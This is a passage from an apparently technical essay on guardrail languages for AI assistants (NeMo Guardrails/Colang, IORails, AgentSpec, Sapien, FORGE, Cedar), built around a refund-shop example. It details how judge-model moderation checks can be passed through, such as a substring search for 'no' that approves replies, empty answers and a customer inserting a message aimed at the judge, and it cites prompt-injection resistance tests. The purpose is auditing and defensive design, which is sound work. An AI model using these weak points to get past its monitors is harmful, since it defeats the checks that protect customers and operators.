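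The 2023 NeMo Guardrails paper prints all three parts of a check on the assistant's replies: a Colang flow, a Python function and a prompt. The flow has five lines below its name:

| Line of the flow | Effect |
|---|---|
| `bot ...` | Matches any reply |
| `$allowed = execute output_moderation` | Runs the Python function and stores the result |
| `if not $allowed` | Continues only if the result is false |
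| `bot remove last message` | Withdraws the reply |
| `bot inform message breaks moderation` | Sends a notice instead |

Only the second line concerns what makes a reply unacceptable, and it only names a function. A static analysis could prove that the flow withdraws a reply whenever the function returns False, but the proof would hold whether the function checked for legal advice, swear words or nothing.

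The function puts the reply into a prompt that asks a judge model whether the text is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". It then converts the answer to lowercase and searches it. In outline:

```text
if the letters "no" appear anywhere in the answer: return False
otherwise: return True
```

This prompt checks whether a reply is legal, ethical and harmless, so it does not enforce Rule 5 (no legal advice). A good judge model would approve "You would probably win in small claims court", and the customer would get the advice. The shop would fix this by rewriting the prompt, without changing the flow. Two companies could therefore run identical Colang scripts and enforce unrelated rules.

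The search for "no" causes errors in both directions:

| Judge model's answer | Outcome for the reply |
|---|---|
| "No." | Blocked |
| "Yes, as far as I know." | Blocked |
| "This is harmful." | Allowed |
| "I cannot help with that." | Blocked |
| "I can't help with that." | Allowed |
| (no text) | Allowed |

The function can block a harmless reply because the judge model wrote "know", which contains "no". A more serious problem is that it approves the reply whenever the judge's answer lacks those two letters. If a reply is so bad that the judge refuses to discuss it, the function blocks the reply if the refusal contains "cannot" but can approve it if the refusal uses "can't" instead. Such answers are probably rare, since the prompt asks for a yes or no and the checks blocked most harmful prompts in the paper's tests, but they are more likely when the text is unusual or alarming.

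The paper's description of the function also reverses the meaning of True, so a developer who rewrote the function from that description would withdraw the good replies and keep the bad ones. Rebedea and colleagues describe their jailbreak check in the same reversed way. Across the paper's four safety checks, the meaning of a positive result also varies:

| Check | "Yes" from the judge model | True in the flow |
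|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt in the user's message | Problem | Acceptable |
| Harmful reply | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Reply not supported by a source text | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Reply that differs from other sampled answers | Acceptable | Problem |

The Python code has to reverse the judge's answer for two of the four. If a developer reused the flow above with the function from the last row, the assistant would withdraw consistent answers and keep doubtful ones. A reviewer would probably find nothing wrong with the line `$allowed = execute check_hallucination`.

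The prompts also differ over time. In a later prompt for user messages, from NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, the judge model answers "no" to allow harmless text, but the 2023 function for replies would block a reply if the answer were "no".

### Explicit decisions in version 0.24

NVIDIA later let developers attach a mapping to an action to translate the action's result into "allowed" or "blocked". According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, the default for actions without a mapping counted True as allowed, blocked any number below 0.5 and allowed everything else. Under this default, a detector that returned 0.9 for "almost certainly legal advice" would have let the reply through, and a score of 0.1 would have blocked it. A function that returned the word "blocked", or returned nothing, would also have allowed the reply.

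Version 0.24.0 removed the mappings in 2026. An action that makes a guardrail decision now returns a `RailOutcome`, which is either allow, block or transform. The third option replaces text, for example to mask a card number. The shop could write its check for Rule 5 like this:

```text
async def check_legal_advice(text):
    answer = await ask_judge(text)
    if answer == "no":
        return RailOutcome.allow()
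    return RailOutcome.block(reason="Possible legal advice")
```

The shop would write the `ask_judge` function, which asks a judge model whether the text contains legal advice and tidies up the answer. Any answer except a plain "no" blocks the reply, including a refusal or an empty answer. The flow then tests `$result.is_blocked`, which has the same meaning for every action. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* gives this consistency as a reason for the change, since developers no longer need a convention about whether True means safe.

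The new format prevents a flow from misinterpreting a decision, but the decision is still made in Python. A developer could make the function above allow everything except a plain "yes", and `RailOutcome` would accept that too. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an action blocks any text with a safety score below 0.7. The action includes the score and threshold in its result, so both can be logged, but a reviewer who has only the Colang script can't find the 0.7.

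Masking also introduces a new possible mistake, because a custom flow has to copy the replacement text into the conversation when an action returns a transform. If the shop's flow for Rule 1 only tested `is_blocked`, it would ignore the masked version and show the customer the full card number.

The same release introduced manifests for the built-in guardrails. A manifest is a file that lists a guardrail's actions, the inputs and software they need, and whether they send messages to an outside service. A privacy officer at the shop could learn from it that another company receives customers' messages, which might not be clear from a flow. The toolkit rejects manifests with duplicate names or references to undeclared actions. The developer has to make sure the other declarations are true.

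NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference* also says that actions decide whether to allow, block or transform, while Colang flows and other runtimes "decide how to present and enforce that decision".

### How much of NVIDIA's catalog runs without Colang

If the action makes the decision, another program can call it without a flow. NVIDIA's second engine, IORails, calls actions this way. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's configuration guide described IORails as an optional early release, but the interface NVIDIA now recommends selects IORails automatically when it can run everything in a configuration.

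NVIDIA publishes a list of which built-in checks each engine can run. Each item on the list is an entry point, the name a developer puts in a configuration file to apply a check at a particular place.

| Where the check applies | Entry points | Run with Colang | Run without Colang |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Assistant's reply | 36 | 36 | 29 |
| Retrieved documents | 11 | 11 | 0 |
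| Tool call | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool result | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 81 | 68 |

(The page's introduction gives each total as one lower, but the individual entries add up to the figures here.)

The six tool checks never ran in Colang, so the fairest comparison excludes them. Of the 81 entry points that run with Colang, 62 (77%) also run without it. Both engines call the same actions and, according to NVIDIA, reach the same decisions. For these 62, the Colang flow mainly determines what happens after the decision, such as how the assistant words its refusal, whereas IORails uses a fixed refusal message.

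Another page, NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, gives what appears to be an older count of 59 out of 78 entry points running without Colang. The three entry points added since then run on both engines.

That leaves 19 entry points that only the Colang engine can run. Seven of them rewrite retrieved documents, and IORails has no retrieval step that could use the result. Another 11 need information that IORails doesn't supply, usually the text of the retrieved documents, though the hallucination check needs the prompt that led to the last reply. The last is a jailbreak test that shares a manifest with a different test, so IORails can't determine which packages it requires. None of these reasons involves a safety decision written in Colang.

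These numbers aren't evidence against using Colang for conversations that take several turns. The catalog consists of ready-made checks, most of which examine one message, document or tool call and so have little need for a flow. IORails keeps no state between turns and can't run dialogue flows, so the refund flow for Rule 3 needs the Colang engine. The order of the steps in that flow is the safety logic, and a reviewer can read it in the script.

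The division between the engines is inconvenient for the shop. It could enforce much of Rules 1, 2 and 5 without Colang, with a regular expression, a CEL comparison and a judge model that has its own prompt. Rule 5 would then consist almost entirely of that prompt. But CEL checks don't work alongside dialogue flows, so if the shop added the flow for Rule 3, it would have to move the $200 comparison into Colang or Python. It would also need the Colang engine to run any Python action of its own, such as `check_legal_advice`.

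The count also gives a popular check the same weight as one nobody uses, and it covers only NVIDIA's own library. Measuring how companies divide their guardrails between script and code would require examining the projects they run.

### The same outlet in other languages

AgentSpec's grammar allows four kinds of predicate: True, False, the negation of another predicate, and a "domain-specific" one. It doesn't restrict the last kind, which developers write in Python. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a rule stops a coding agent from printing content from untrusted websites. The rule's `request_untrusted_source` predicate looks up web addresses from the agent's program in a list of approved sites. The researchers acknowledge that following data through the program would make detection more accurate. A program that assembled an address from two pieces might well go undetected, and a reviewer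 couldn't tell this from reading the rule.

Sapien's predicates are also Python functions, but their code comes with the policy, so a reviewer can see both. Tiffany and colleagues note that languages designed for static analysis often restrict tests on stored values to simple equality, to keep questions about policies decidable. Sapien runs its predicates only during enforcement, so its designers could allow ordinary Python.

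A Sapien policy also includes the wording of any question sent to a judge model. The model that writes the policies is told to prefer ordinary code. Enforcement took an average of 0.6 judge calls per AgentDojo task and 1.03 per Toolathlon task. These judgments can be wrong in mundane ways. One check blocked an update to a rent payment because the user called it a "standing order" and the database listed it as a single payment.

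Mistakes can also occur in how a policy refers to a tool. One AgentDojo policy gave a parameter the wrong name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. If the shop wrote `payment_method` where its refund tool expects `method`, the same kind of error could permit a refund to any card. Checking the policy's parameter names against the tool's description would catch this without any analysis of the Python code.

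FORGE's Datalog rules can call foreign functions, which are defined outside the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes using them to access outside data, process text and run classifiers. One of the paper's policies lets an agent read a file only if the agent's clearance is at least as high as the file's security level. A reviewer can see that comparison in the rule, but functions supply the two levels. An airline policy forbids the agent to book bags that the customer hasn't requested. Whether "I might bring a suitcase" counts as a request depends on how the system parses the conversation.

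At Amazon's gateway, checks that Cedar can't express go into a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. The proofs about the Cedar policies still hold, but a reviewer who has only the policy file can't tell that the Lambda function exists. If the function could change a tool call after Cedar had approved it, the proofs wouldn't cover the call that reached the tool.

| Language | Where the extra logic goes | What a reviewer can see in the script or policy |
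|---|---|---|
| Colang | Python action | The action's name and the response to its result |
| AgentSpec | Python predicate | The predicate's name and any fixed values, such as 200 |
| Sapien | Python predicate or judge model | The predicate's code and the question for the judge |
| FORGE | Foreign function | The function's name and arguments |
| Cedar at Amazon's gateway | Lambda function | Nothing |

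### What a richer language could take back

The logic that leaves these scripts falls into four kinds:

| Kind of logic | In the refund assistant | In the published systems |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Is this 16-digit number a card number? | AgentSpec's comparisons with a limit |
| Error handling | What happens if the judge model doesn't answer? | NVIDIA's old default for unrecognized results |
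| Outside data | Has this customer passed the identity check? | FORGE's clearance levels |
| Judgments of meaning | Is this reply legal advice? | The 2023 moderation prompt |

Computation is the easiest kind of logic to move back into the language. AgentSpec needs a Python function to compare a refund with $200, while Cedar and CEL can do this in the policy itself. In the Sapien policy for Rule 4, each of the two Python functions contains a single comparison. Moving such comparisons into the language would make scripts only slightly harder to analyze.

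Recognizing a payment card number takes a little more arithmetic, because its last digit is a check digit. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit, starting from the second-to-last and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits and checks that the total is divisible by 10. About nine in ten random 16-digit numbers fail this test, so it would rule out most of the order numbers that a simple pattern mistakes for cards. The test takes a fixed number of steps for a given length, so a language without general loops could offer it as a built-in function.

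Palumbo and colleagues propose adding operators for time to FORGE's language. The shop could then write a rule such as "no more than two refunds an hour" without tracking timestamps by hand. But moving computation back into the script can make it harder to analyze, as with Dogwood's temporal conditions, even if the reviewer has fewer files to read.

Error handling could also move into the script, which makes sense because the right response to a failure depends on the rule. If the identity service is down, Rule 3 requires the shop to stop paying refunds. The right response is less clear for Rule 5. Suppose the judge model fails on 50 of the shop's 10,000 replies a day, and one reply in 1,000 contains legal advice. If the shop let the 50 unchecked replies through, a customer would get legal advice because of a failed check about once every 20 days. If it blocked them, it would frustrate up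 to 50 customers every day. Letting them through looks better on these numbers, unless customers can make the judge fail on purpose.

The engine's own code now often determines this choice. When an action crashes, NVIDIA's Colang engine usually returns an internal-error response, while IORails usually treats the crash as a block. NVIDIA says that before version 0.24.0, the toolkit could count an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a passed check, much as the 2023 function did. The next release had to update the code that reads those answers to handle a newer safety model.

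A missing package can cause a similar problem. IORails won't start a check without the packages it requires, but by default the recommended interface then switches to the Colang engine. That engine doesn't detect the missing package until the first request that needs it, so the shop could learn of the problem from a customer. Developers can prevent the switch with a setting that makes the program stop at startup.

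`RailOutcome` has no value for "the check didn't work". If it had one, the script could specify a response for each rule, such as passing a refund request to a human or sending a fixed reply.

A richer language could hold only some of the outside data. If it can store values, it can keep the result of an order lookup, as Sapien does, so the application doesn't have to supply it again. A policy could also include a short list of approved websites. But the amount a customer paid will always have to come from the payment system, and a script can only identify that source and describe the data it expects. NVIDIA's manifests do some of this for built-in guardrails. Most of the entry points that IORails can't run also need outside data, in their case the retrieved documents.

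Judgments of meaning are the hardest to move back into the language, because even a richer language wouldn't contain a definition of legal advice. It could contain the prompt, as a Sapien policy does, and the confidence level at which the assistant should stop. Palumbo and colleagues suggest an extension that would let rules use a classifier's uncertainty instead of reducing it to true or false.

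Giving the script access to a judge model's probabilities could help with conversations that drift toward legal advice. Suppose the model gives each of three replies a 40% chance of being legal advice, and the shop blocks anything above 50%. All three replies pass, and the script receives only "allowed" each time. If the estimates are accurate and independent, the chance that at least one reply was legal advice is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A script that received the probabilities could hand the conversation to a human after the second or third reply. The shop would still need to test the model's estimates against real conversations, because the calculation depends on their accuracy.

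## Does a restricted language make guardrails easier to audit?

Moving a check from Python into a guardrail script is worthwhile only if the script is easier to audit than the Python. Restricting the language clearly helps tools that prove properties of the rules. Whether it helps human readers depends on the language, and experiments on temporal logic are discouraging. It is easy to explain a past decision from a log if a rule made it, but hard if a judge model did.

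### The case for restriction

The rule of least power began as advice about reusing information. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn compare two ways of putting weather data on the web. If the publisher uses a simple data format, anybody can write a program to tabulate the temperatures, average them or combine them with other data. But if the publisher writes a Java applet (a small program that runs in the browser), a search engine may not even be able to detect that it concerns the weather, and somebody has to run the applet to see what it shows.

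An audit reuses a policy that was written for an engine to enforce. A compliance officer might want to list every limit in the company, or compare this month's limits with last month's. Both are easy if the shop's policy states its $200 limit as `amount <= 200`. If a Python function calculates the limit from the customer's purchase history, the officer has to read the function or test it on many customers.

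A restricted language also rules out some kinds of harm. Unlike a Python check, a Cedar policy can't email order histories to a stranger, because the language has no way to send anything, so a reviewer doesn't have to look for this. *Cedar* also notes that when access checks are spread through an application, adding a new type of user means editing several places, and a developer can easily miss one.

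None of this strictly requires a new language. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn accept that simple idioms in a powerful language can be clear enough. They also mention JSON, a data format made up of the purely descriptive part of JavaScript. The shop could keep its limits in a plain Python table. But Python would let the next developer replace a number in that table with a function call, whereas Cedar would reject a policy with the same change.

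### Reading a small language

In *Comparing General-Purpose and Domain-Specific Languages*, Kosar, Oliveira and colleagues (2010) tested whether programmers understand a special-purpose language better than a library for a general-purpose one. They compared XAML, a special-purpose language for describing a program's windows and buttons, with C# Forms, a C# library that does the same job. Thirty-six second-year computer science students had short tutorials on both and then answered 22 questions about each. This took them more than three hours on average.

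| Share of correct answers | XAML | C# Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the notation | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Understanding a program | 64.6% | 50.9% |
| Changing a program | 71.0% | 33.3% |
| All questions | 64.3% | 43.4% |

The students did better with XAML, although their median rating of their own knowledge, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1 for XAML and 4 for C# Forms. The advantage was largest when they had to change a program, which is encouraging for a shop that occasionally raises a limit. But on one of the eleven types of question, where they had to pick out statements that were valid in the language but made no sense, they did slightly worse with XAML (35% against 39%). That type is probably the closest of the eleven to auditing.

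Kosar, Mernik and Carver (2012), in *Program comprehension of domain-specific and general-purpose languages*, ran three experiments in different domains and found that developers were more accurate and efficient with domain-specific languages than with general-purpose ones. Wilson (2021), in *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages*, reviews a 2018 replication that found the same result when participants used full programming environments and each worked with only one kind of language. Wilson thinks the burden of proof now falls on people who doubt that domain-specific languages help, but he would like to see well-designed ones compared with badly designed ones, "because there are certainly lots of the latter".

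These results probably carry over to questions like "what is the refund limit?" in a Cedar or Agent Script file. They are weaker evidence about scripts that call host code. A XAML file contains most of what a reader needs to predict how a window will look, but a reader can't tell what NVIDIA's 2023 moderation flow blocks from the flow alone. The participants were also programmers, while the shop may want a lawyer to read its rules.

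### Temporal logic is small but easy to misread

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has only a handful of operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to doubt that this makes it quick to learn after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing the logic and the audience didn't notice. They asked students and researchers to explain formulas in English and to turn English sentences into formulas, mostly about a panel of colored lights. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions about LTLf, the version for traces that end.

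| Share of wrong answers | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| LTL, 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| LTL, 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |
| LTLf, 22 students in 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| LTLf, 18 students in 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| LTLf, 24 respondents from an expert symposium | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The LTLf students had also just finished lectures and homework on the subject, while the symposium group had only a brief introduction to the research project. Even so, specialists got about a third of their formulas wrong.

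The most common mistake in writing LTL formulas was to leave out "always". In the shop's formula for Rule 3, that would produce:

```text
issue_refund -> once identity_verified
```

Without "always", this formula applies only to the first event of the conversation, although it looks like it means "a refund requires an earlier identity check". If the first event is the customer's greeting, the formula is true, and the monitor will never block a refund.

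"Until" also caused errors. In everyday English, "no refund until the customer is verified" doesn't imply that anybody will ever verify the customer, but in LTL the condition after "until" must eventually come true. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud got this wrong at least once. A developer with the same misconception might write Rule 3 as `not refund until verified` and leave out the second half, which allows conversations without any refund. A live monitor would still block the right refunds, but a check of finished conversations would report a violation whenever an unverified customer had only asked about delivery times.

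English keywords don't solve the problem, since the 57 students were already writing `always` and `until` rather than symbols. The keyword `after` added to the confusion because it meant "in the next state" in the students' tool, and the researchers later renamed it `next_state`.

People were much better at judging examples. When asked whether a particular trace satisfied a formula, the LTLf students were wrong 2% to 3% of the time and the symposium group 8% of the time. A shop with temporal rules could therefore ask its lawyers to review sample conversations, each with the monitor's verdict, instead of formulas. A sample with a refund and no identity check would reveal the missing "always".

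Most guardrail languages don't use temporal logic, though Agentproof's policies and Dogwood's conditions come close. The studies are still relevant to the other languages because they show that a less expressive language can be hard to read. LTLf can express far fewer rules than Python, but many reviewers would find `if not identity_verified: block()` easier to check than an LTLf formula with "until".

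### What a proof about Rule 5 covers

A policy without loops has a limited number of paths, so an analysis tool can account for all of them. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a solver can usually rule out most of them in groups. If the policy decides one request at a time and uses only simple comparisons, a tool like Cedar's can determine whether it ever allows a $300 refund that no human approved, or whether it contains a rule that never affects the decision.

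For Rule 5, the shop might want to prove that a refusal always follows a positive flag from the judge model. A simplified script could be:

```text
$flagged = judge(reply)
if $flagged
  send refusal
else
  send reply
```

The analysis tool can't predict the judge model's answer, so it replaces the call with an unknown value and considers everything the call might return:

| Value of `$flagged` | What the customer receives |
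|---|---|
| True | The refusal |
| False | The reply |
| Nothing, because the judge failed | The reply, if the language treats a missing value as false |

The only row with a positive flag ends in the refusal, which completes the proof. The last row also shows a gap, since a reply can go out without the judge having cleared it. Ordinary testing could easily miss this if the judge rarely fails.

But as with NVIDIA's moderation flow, the proof holds for every judge, including one that always answers False. Suppose the shop sends 10,000 replies a day, 10 of them contain legal advice, and the judge misses 10% of those. The judge flags nine, the script refuses all nine, and one customer a day gets legal advice. The chance that a given piece of legal advice reaches the customer is:

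```text
P(judge misses it) + P(judge flags it) × P(script mishandles the flag)
```

The proof makes the last factor zero, so the result is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0, or 10%. If the script mishandled one flag in 100, the result would be 10.9%. The proof therefore lowers the result by less than one percentage point, while a judge that missed half as many cases would lower it by about five. The proof helps much more with Rule 2 (no refund above $200 without a human), because the comparison with $200 is in the script.

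Predicates in host code can also cause false alarms. Suppose two Python functions, `above_200` and `above_500`, test the size of a refund. The tool treats the functions as unrelated, so it may warn about a refund that passes only the `above_500` test, even though every refund above $500 is also above $200. The developer can add this relationship as an assumption, but the proof then depends on the functions satisfying it. Dantas and colleagues describe a broader form of this problem in research on agents, where a tool may verify an inaccurate formal model.

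### What a log has to contain

To explain a past decision, an auditor needs to know what went into it and, ideally, to be able to repeat it.

| Who or what decided | What the log needs | Does a replay give the same decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The request, the data the rule used and the version of the policy | Yes, with a deterministic engine such as Cedar's |
| Host code | The inputs, the versions of the code and its libraries, the settings, and every answer from a database or outside service | Usually, if the replay uses the recorded answers |
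| A judge model | The full text and prompt, the model's version and settings, its raw answer, and the version of the code that interpreted the answer | Not necessarily |

If the shop's policy blocks a $300 refund, the entry could be as short as "amount 300, approved false, policy version 12". Anybody with the policy can check that by hand. An entry for Rule 3 would also have to identify the tool result that made `identityVerified` true.

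A judge model's false alarms are much easier to find in logs than its misses. Suppose the judge from the earlier example also flags 1% of harmless replies. The day's log would contain about 109 refusals, nine of them justified, and the shop could read them all. It would also contain about 9,890 cleared replies, including the one with legal advice that the judge missed. Someone who read 100 of these at random every day would find a miss about once every 100 days.

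The records available in NVIDIA's toolkit depend on the engine. According to NVIDIA, the Colang engine can return the conversation's Colang history and a list of internal events, and it has a debugging function called `explain()`. If the model labeled a legal question "ask about returns", an auditor could see from the history why the legal advice flow never started, but not why the model chose that label. IORails, the engine without Colang, has none of these three features, but it records which checks ran and which model calls they made.

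If a developer requests the Colang history from IORails, it normally raises an error instead of returning an empty log. But when the shop streams replies, showing them to the customer as the model writes them, IORails ignores the request without raising an error. Neither engine returns its structured log for streamed replies. Both can send traces to outside monitoring software, so a shop that streams replies should probably set that up before it needs to investigate a complaint.

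### Policies in plain English

The strongest alternative to a restricted language is to write the policy in English and have a reasoning model apply it. The shop's lawyer could write Rule 5 like this:

```text
Flag a reply if it describes the customer's legal rights, predicts the
result of a dispute, or recommends a legal step.
Do not flag a reply that only states the shop's own return policy.
```

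Flag: "You would probably win in small claims court."
Do not flag: "You have 30 days to return it."
```

This policy contains the rule itself, not just the name of a function. It even settles a case that lawyers could dispute, since the model should flag "The law may give you longer than 30 days" as describing a legal right. Nobody has to translate the lawyer's intention into logic, where one missing "always" can disable a rule. If the lawyer changes the policy, nobody has to retrain the model. *LPG* (2026) presents this as the main attraction of such guardrails, since companies' rules change faster than developers can retrain a classifier.

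In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which read a policy and a text, reason in writing, and label the text. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). The larger model was correct in 46.3% of cases, the smaller one in 43.6%, and an internal OpenAI model in 52.2%.

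Those figures understate how accurate the models are on each policy. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%.

More recent results depend heavily on the task. *AdaGuard* (2026) compares guardrail models on seven safety benchmarks and a test with custom policies. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an overall F1 score of 90.5 out of 100, where F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms. Gemma 4 26B, a general model with no special guardrail training, scored 90.3, so the shop might not need a specialized model.

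*SafePyramid* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a model must name exactly the rules a conversation breaks. It uses 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, which tests understanding of individual rules. Its score fell to 35.3% when rules depended on one another and to 12.9% when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. Later models may well do better.

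The *AdaGuard* scores are probably the better guide for Rule 5 alone, which is a single yes-or-no question. *SafePyramid* is more relevant to tracing, because a guardrail that blocks a reply under the wrong rule leaves a misleading log. *SafePyramid* also found that models did better when the policy had a more structured layout, so some of the structure of a restricted language may be useful even when a model reads the rules.

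The log can include a judge model's written reasoning for each decision, but this reasoning isn't a reliable record of why the model decided as it did. OpenAI warns that it can contain hallucinations, including statements that don't reflect the policy. An auditor could therefore read a persuasive explanation that relies on a clause the lawyer never wrote. The reasoning is still useful for spotting misunderstandings.

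The verdict may also change from one run to the next, because models usually generate text with some randomness. If a model flags a borderline reply 70% of the time, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). OpenAI's report doesn't measure how often this happens, but the shop could by submitting the same replies repeatedly.

Testing also can't replace a proof. Suppose the model catches all 300 examples of legal advice in the shop's test. A model that misses 1% would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the shop could be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but only for replies like those in the test. A customer might get the shop's assistant to write a different kind of reply, such as one that includes a message to the judge. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to make the models say "access granted" against instructions, and the larger model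 resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. This is only indirect evidence of how the models would handle a message like that, because the test used them as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against.

Writing Rule 2 in English would help much less. A lawyer can already read `amount <= 200`, and using a model to apply an English version would add delay and a chance of error to a comparison that ordinary code gets right every time.

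Speed is also a problem for Rule 5. *LPG* reports that guardrails with written reasoning ran more than ten times slower in its tests, and proposes moving some of the reasoning into the model's internal calculations, which would presumably leave an auditor less to read. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model examines, and sometimes lets that model finish after the user has received a response. The shop could accept a late check for legal advice if it were willing to send a correction afterward. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy, but the shop's lawyer couldn't read the rule in such a classifier.

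## Can a language model write the rules?

The shop could use a model once, to translate its English policy into a guardrail language, and let an ordinary engine apply the result, instead of having a model apply the policy to every reply. Greenman and colleagues found that even specialists often get temporal formulas wrong, so the shop's developers probably shouldn't write them by hand. If a model could draft these formulas reliably, the shop could choose a more expressive language or one with more difficult syntax. But somebody would still have to check that each formula matches the policy's intended meaning.

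### From a diagram to Colang

*CoDial* starts from a diagram of a task, stored as a list of steps and arrows. A step can ask the user for information, call an outside function or tell the user something, and an arrow can have a condition such as "Success". A model turns the diagram into a Colang 2.0 program.

Most models don't know Colang, so the researchers had to teach it in the prompt. In their "free" method, the prompt contains hand-picked parts of NVIDIA's documentation, and the model designs the program itself. In the "structured" method, the prompt prescribes the program's layout, which is a loop that waits for a message, updates every slot and then works through nested `if` statements that follow the diagram. The researchers also tried retrieving documentation automatically and fine-tuning a small model on Colang examples, but a prompt with examples worked best.

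The programs were tested on STAR, a set of recorded conversations between people covering 24 tasks, such as changing a ride booking. In each conversation, one person played the assistant and followed a diagram, and the program had to choose the same next action as that person. GPT-4o wrote the programs in the table, and the smaller GPT-4o mini handled the language tasks while the programs ran.

| Method | Correct next actions |
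|---|---|
| No generated steps; the model reads a description of the task | 43.0% |
| Free | 36.1% |
| Structured | 57.3% |
| Structured, with three follow-up requests to correct the code | 60.1% |

The free programs did worse than having no program steps. An older system with a handwritten Python program scored 68.0%, but its developers had trained its model on similar tasks. Some of the actions counted as wrong were probably acceptable, because there is often more than one sensible reply.

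The quality of the diagrams mattered more than the follow-up requests. The corrected structured programs scored 51.1% with the original STAR diagrams. The score rose nine points when the researchers edited the diagrams to match what people had done in the conversations, for example by adding a step for searches that find nothing.

Syntax was a smaller problem. GPT-4o wrote 96 programs, of which 86% passed Colang's syntax check, and the researchers regenerated the rest. Typical errors included closing an `if` block with an `end` tag, which Colang doesn't have. Newer models should make fewer such errors, but a syntax check can't detect a missing safety step.

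One of the printed free programs seems to have this problem. It is meant to collect a customer's name and booking ID before changing a ride, but the flow that makes the change waits only for a message like "Change pickup time" and doesn't check whether the customer has given those details. A refund program with the same structure would break Rule 3 (verify identity before any refund). The structured version of the ride program asks for any missing details before making the change.

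Even the structured programs depend heavily on the model that runs alongside them, which fills the slots through Colang's `...` operator. The shop's diagram would therefore have to specify identity verification as a call to an outside function, not a slot. Such calls also need checking, since only 74.9% of the calls to outside services in the STAR tests were correct.

A second test used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and taxis. MultiWOZ has no diagrams, so the researchers wrote their own. With GPT-4o mini at runtime, the programs met users' requests in 54.6% of conversations. The rate rose to 70.8% with a version of GPT-5 mini, and to 75.3% when the researchers gave the GPT-4o mini programs the correct slot values. Many failures therefore came from misreading the user rather than from the generated code.

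### Ten forms to fill in

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the model much less freedom. Their system checks an agent's plan against formulas in temporal logic before any tool runs. Some of the formulas come from the user's request, but the model that reads the request never writes logic. It chooses from ten forms, such as "b only after a" or "after a, never b", and fills in the names of tools. Ordinary code rejects any unknown name and compiles the rest. For Rule 3, the result might be:

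```text
Model's choice:  precedence: issue_refund only after verify_customer
Compiled logic:  AG(call_issue_refund -> verify_customer_called)
```

`AG` means "at every point on every possible path", so the model can't make the common mistake of leaving out "always". But `verify_customer_called` becomes true even if the check fails. The shop would need to add a predicate for a successful check to the fixed vocabulary. The model could then use a form that permits a tool only when a given predicate holds.

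The researchers tested this on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared the tools the model listed as required with the tools in each task's known solution that change something. The model got exactly the right set in 85 tasks (88%). In three more, it correctly marked an action as conditional, which the answer key couldn't represent.

They also had four models write the logic directly, and counted how many formulas were well formed and used only known names.

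| Method | Usable formulas | Tasks with no unusable formula (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, GPT-4.1 nano | 182 of 655 | 12 |
| Direct, GPT-4.1 mini | 574 of 612 | 79 |
| Direct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 493 of 494 | 96 |
| Direct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 551 of 554 | 94 |
| Forms, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 182 of 182 | 97 |

Nikolaou and colleagues take this as support for the forms. The evidence is overwhelming for the weakest model, but Haiku produced only one unusable formula in 494 without the forms. With current models, the forms probably help more by limiting what a reviewer has to understand. Ten templates are easier to learn than a whole logic, and an expert can check the compiler once.

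A usable formula can still miss part of the request. In one example, a user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The compiled formula requires that a password change remain possible after the agent has read the transactions, so a plan that always changed the password would satisfy it. In a separate test of 20 cases, the extracted formulas all matched handwritten ones, but the researchers had written the cases to fit the forms.

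The vocabulary also limits which mistakes the model can make. The forms can't contain numbers, so Rule 2 would need a predicate such as `refund_above_limit`. The developer would set the $200 limit when writing that predicate, so any mistake in the amount would be the developer's rather than the model's.

### Drafting Cedar from English

Mondl and Maisel translate whole policy documents into Cedar. Their program first builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, so that a draft can't refer to a tool or field that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the policies, and two critics check them. The "hard" critic is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, conflicts with the schema, contradictions, and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic uses two model calls to judge whether the draft matches the original English. Gemini then uses the critics' feedback to write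 another draft.

The test policy had 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Another team had written symbolic checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and Maisel replayed recorded runs through their Cedar policies and report that these policies cover substantially more of the test policy's text. Their main evidence is how often the Cedar policies blocked a run, which is a poor measure of accuracy because a policy that forbids everything would block every run.

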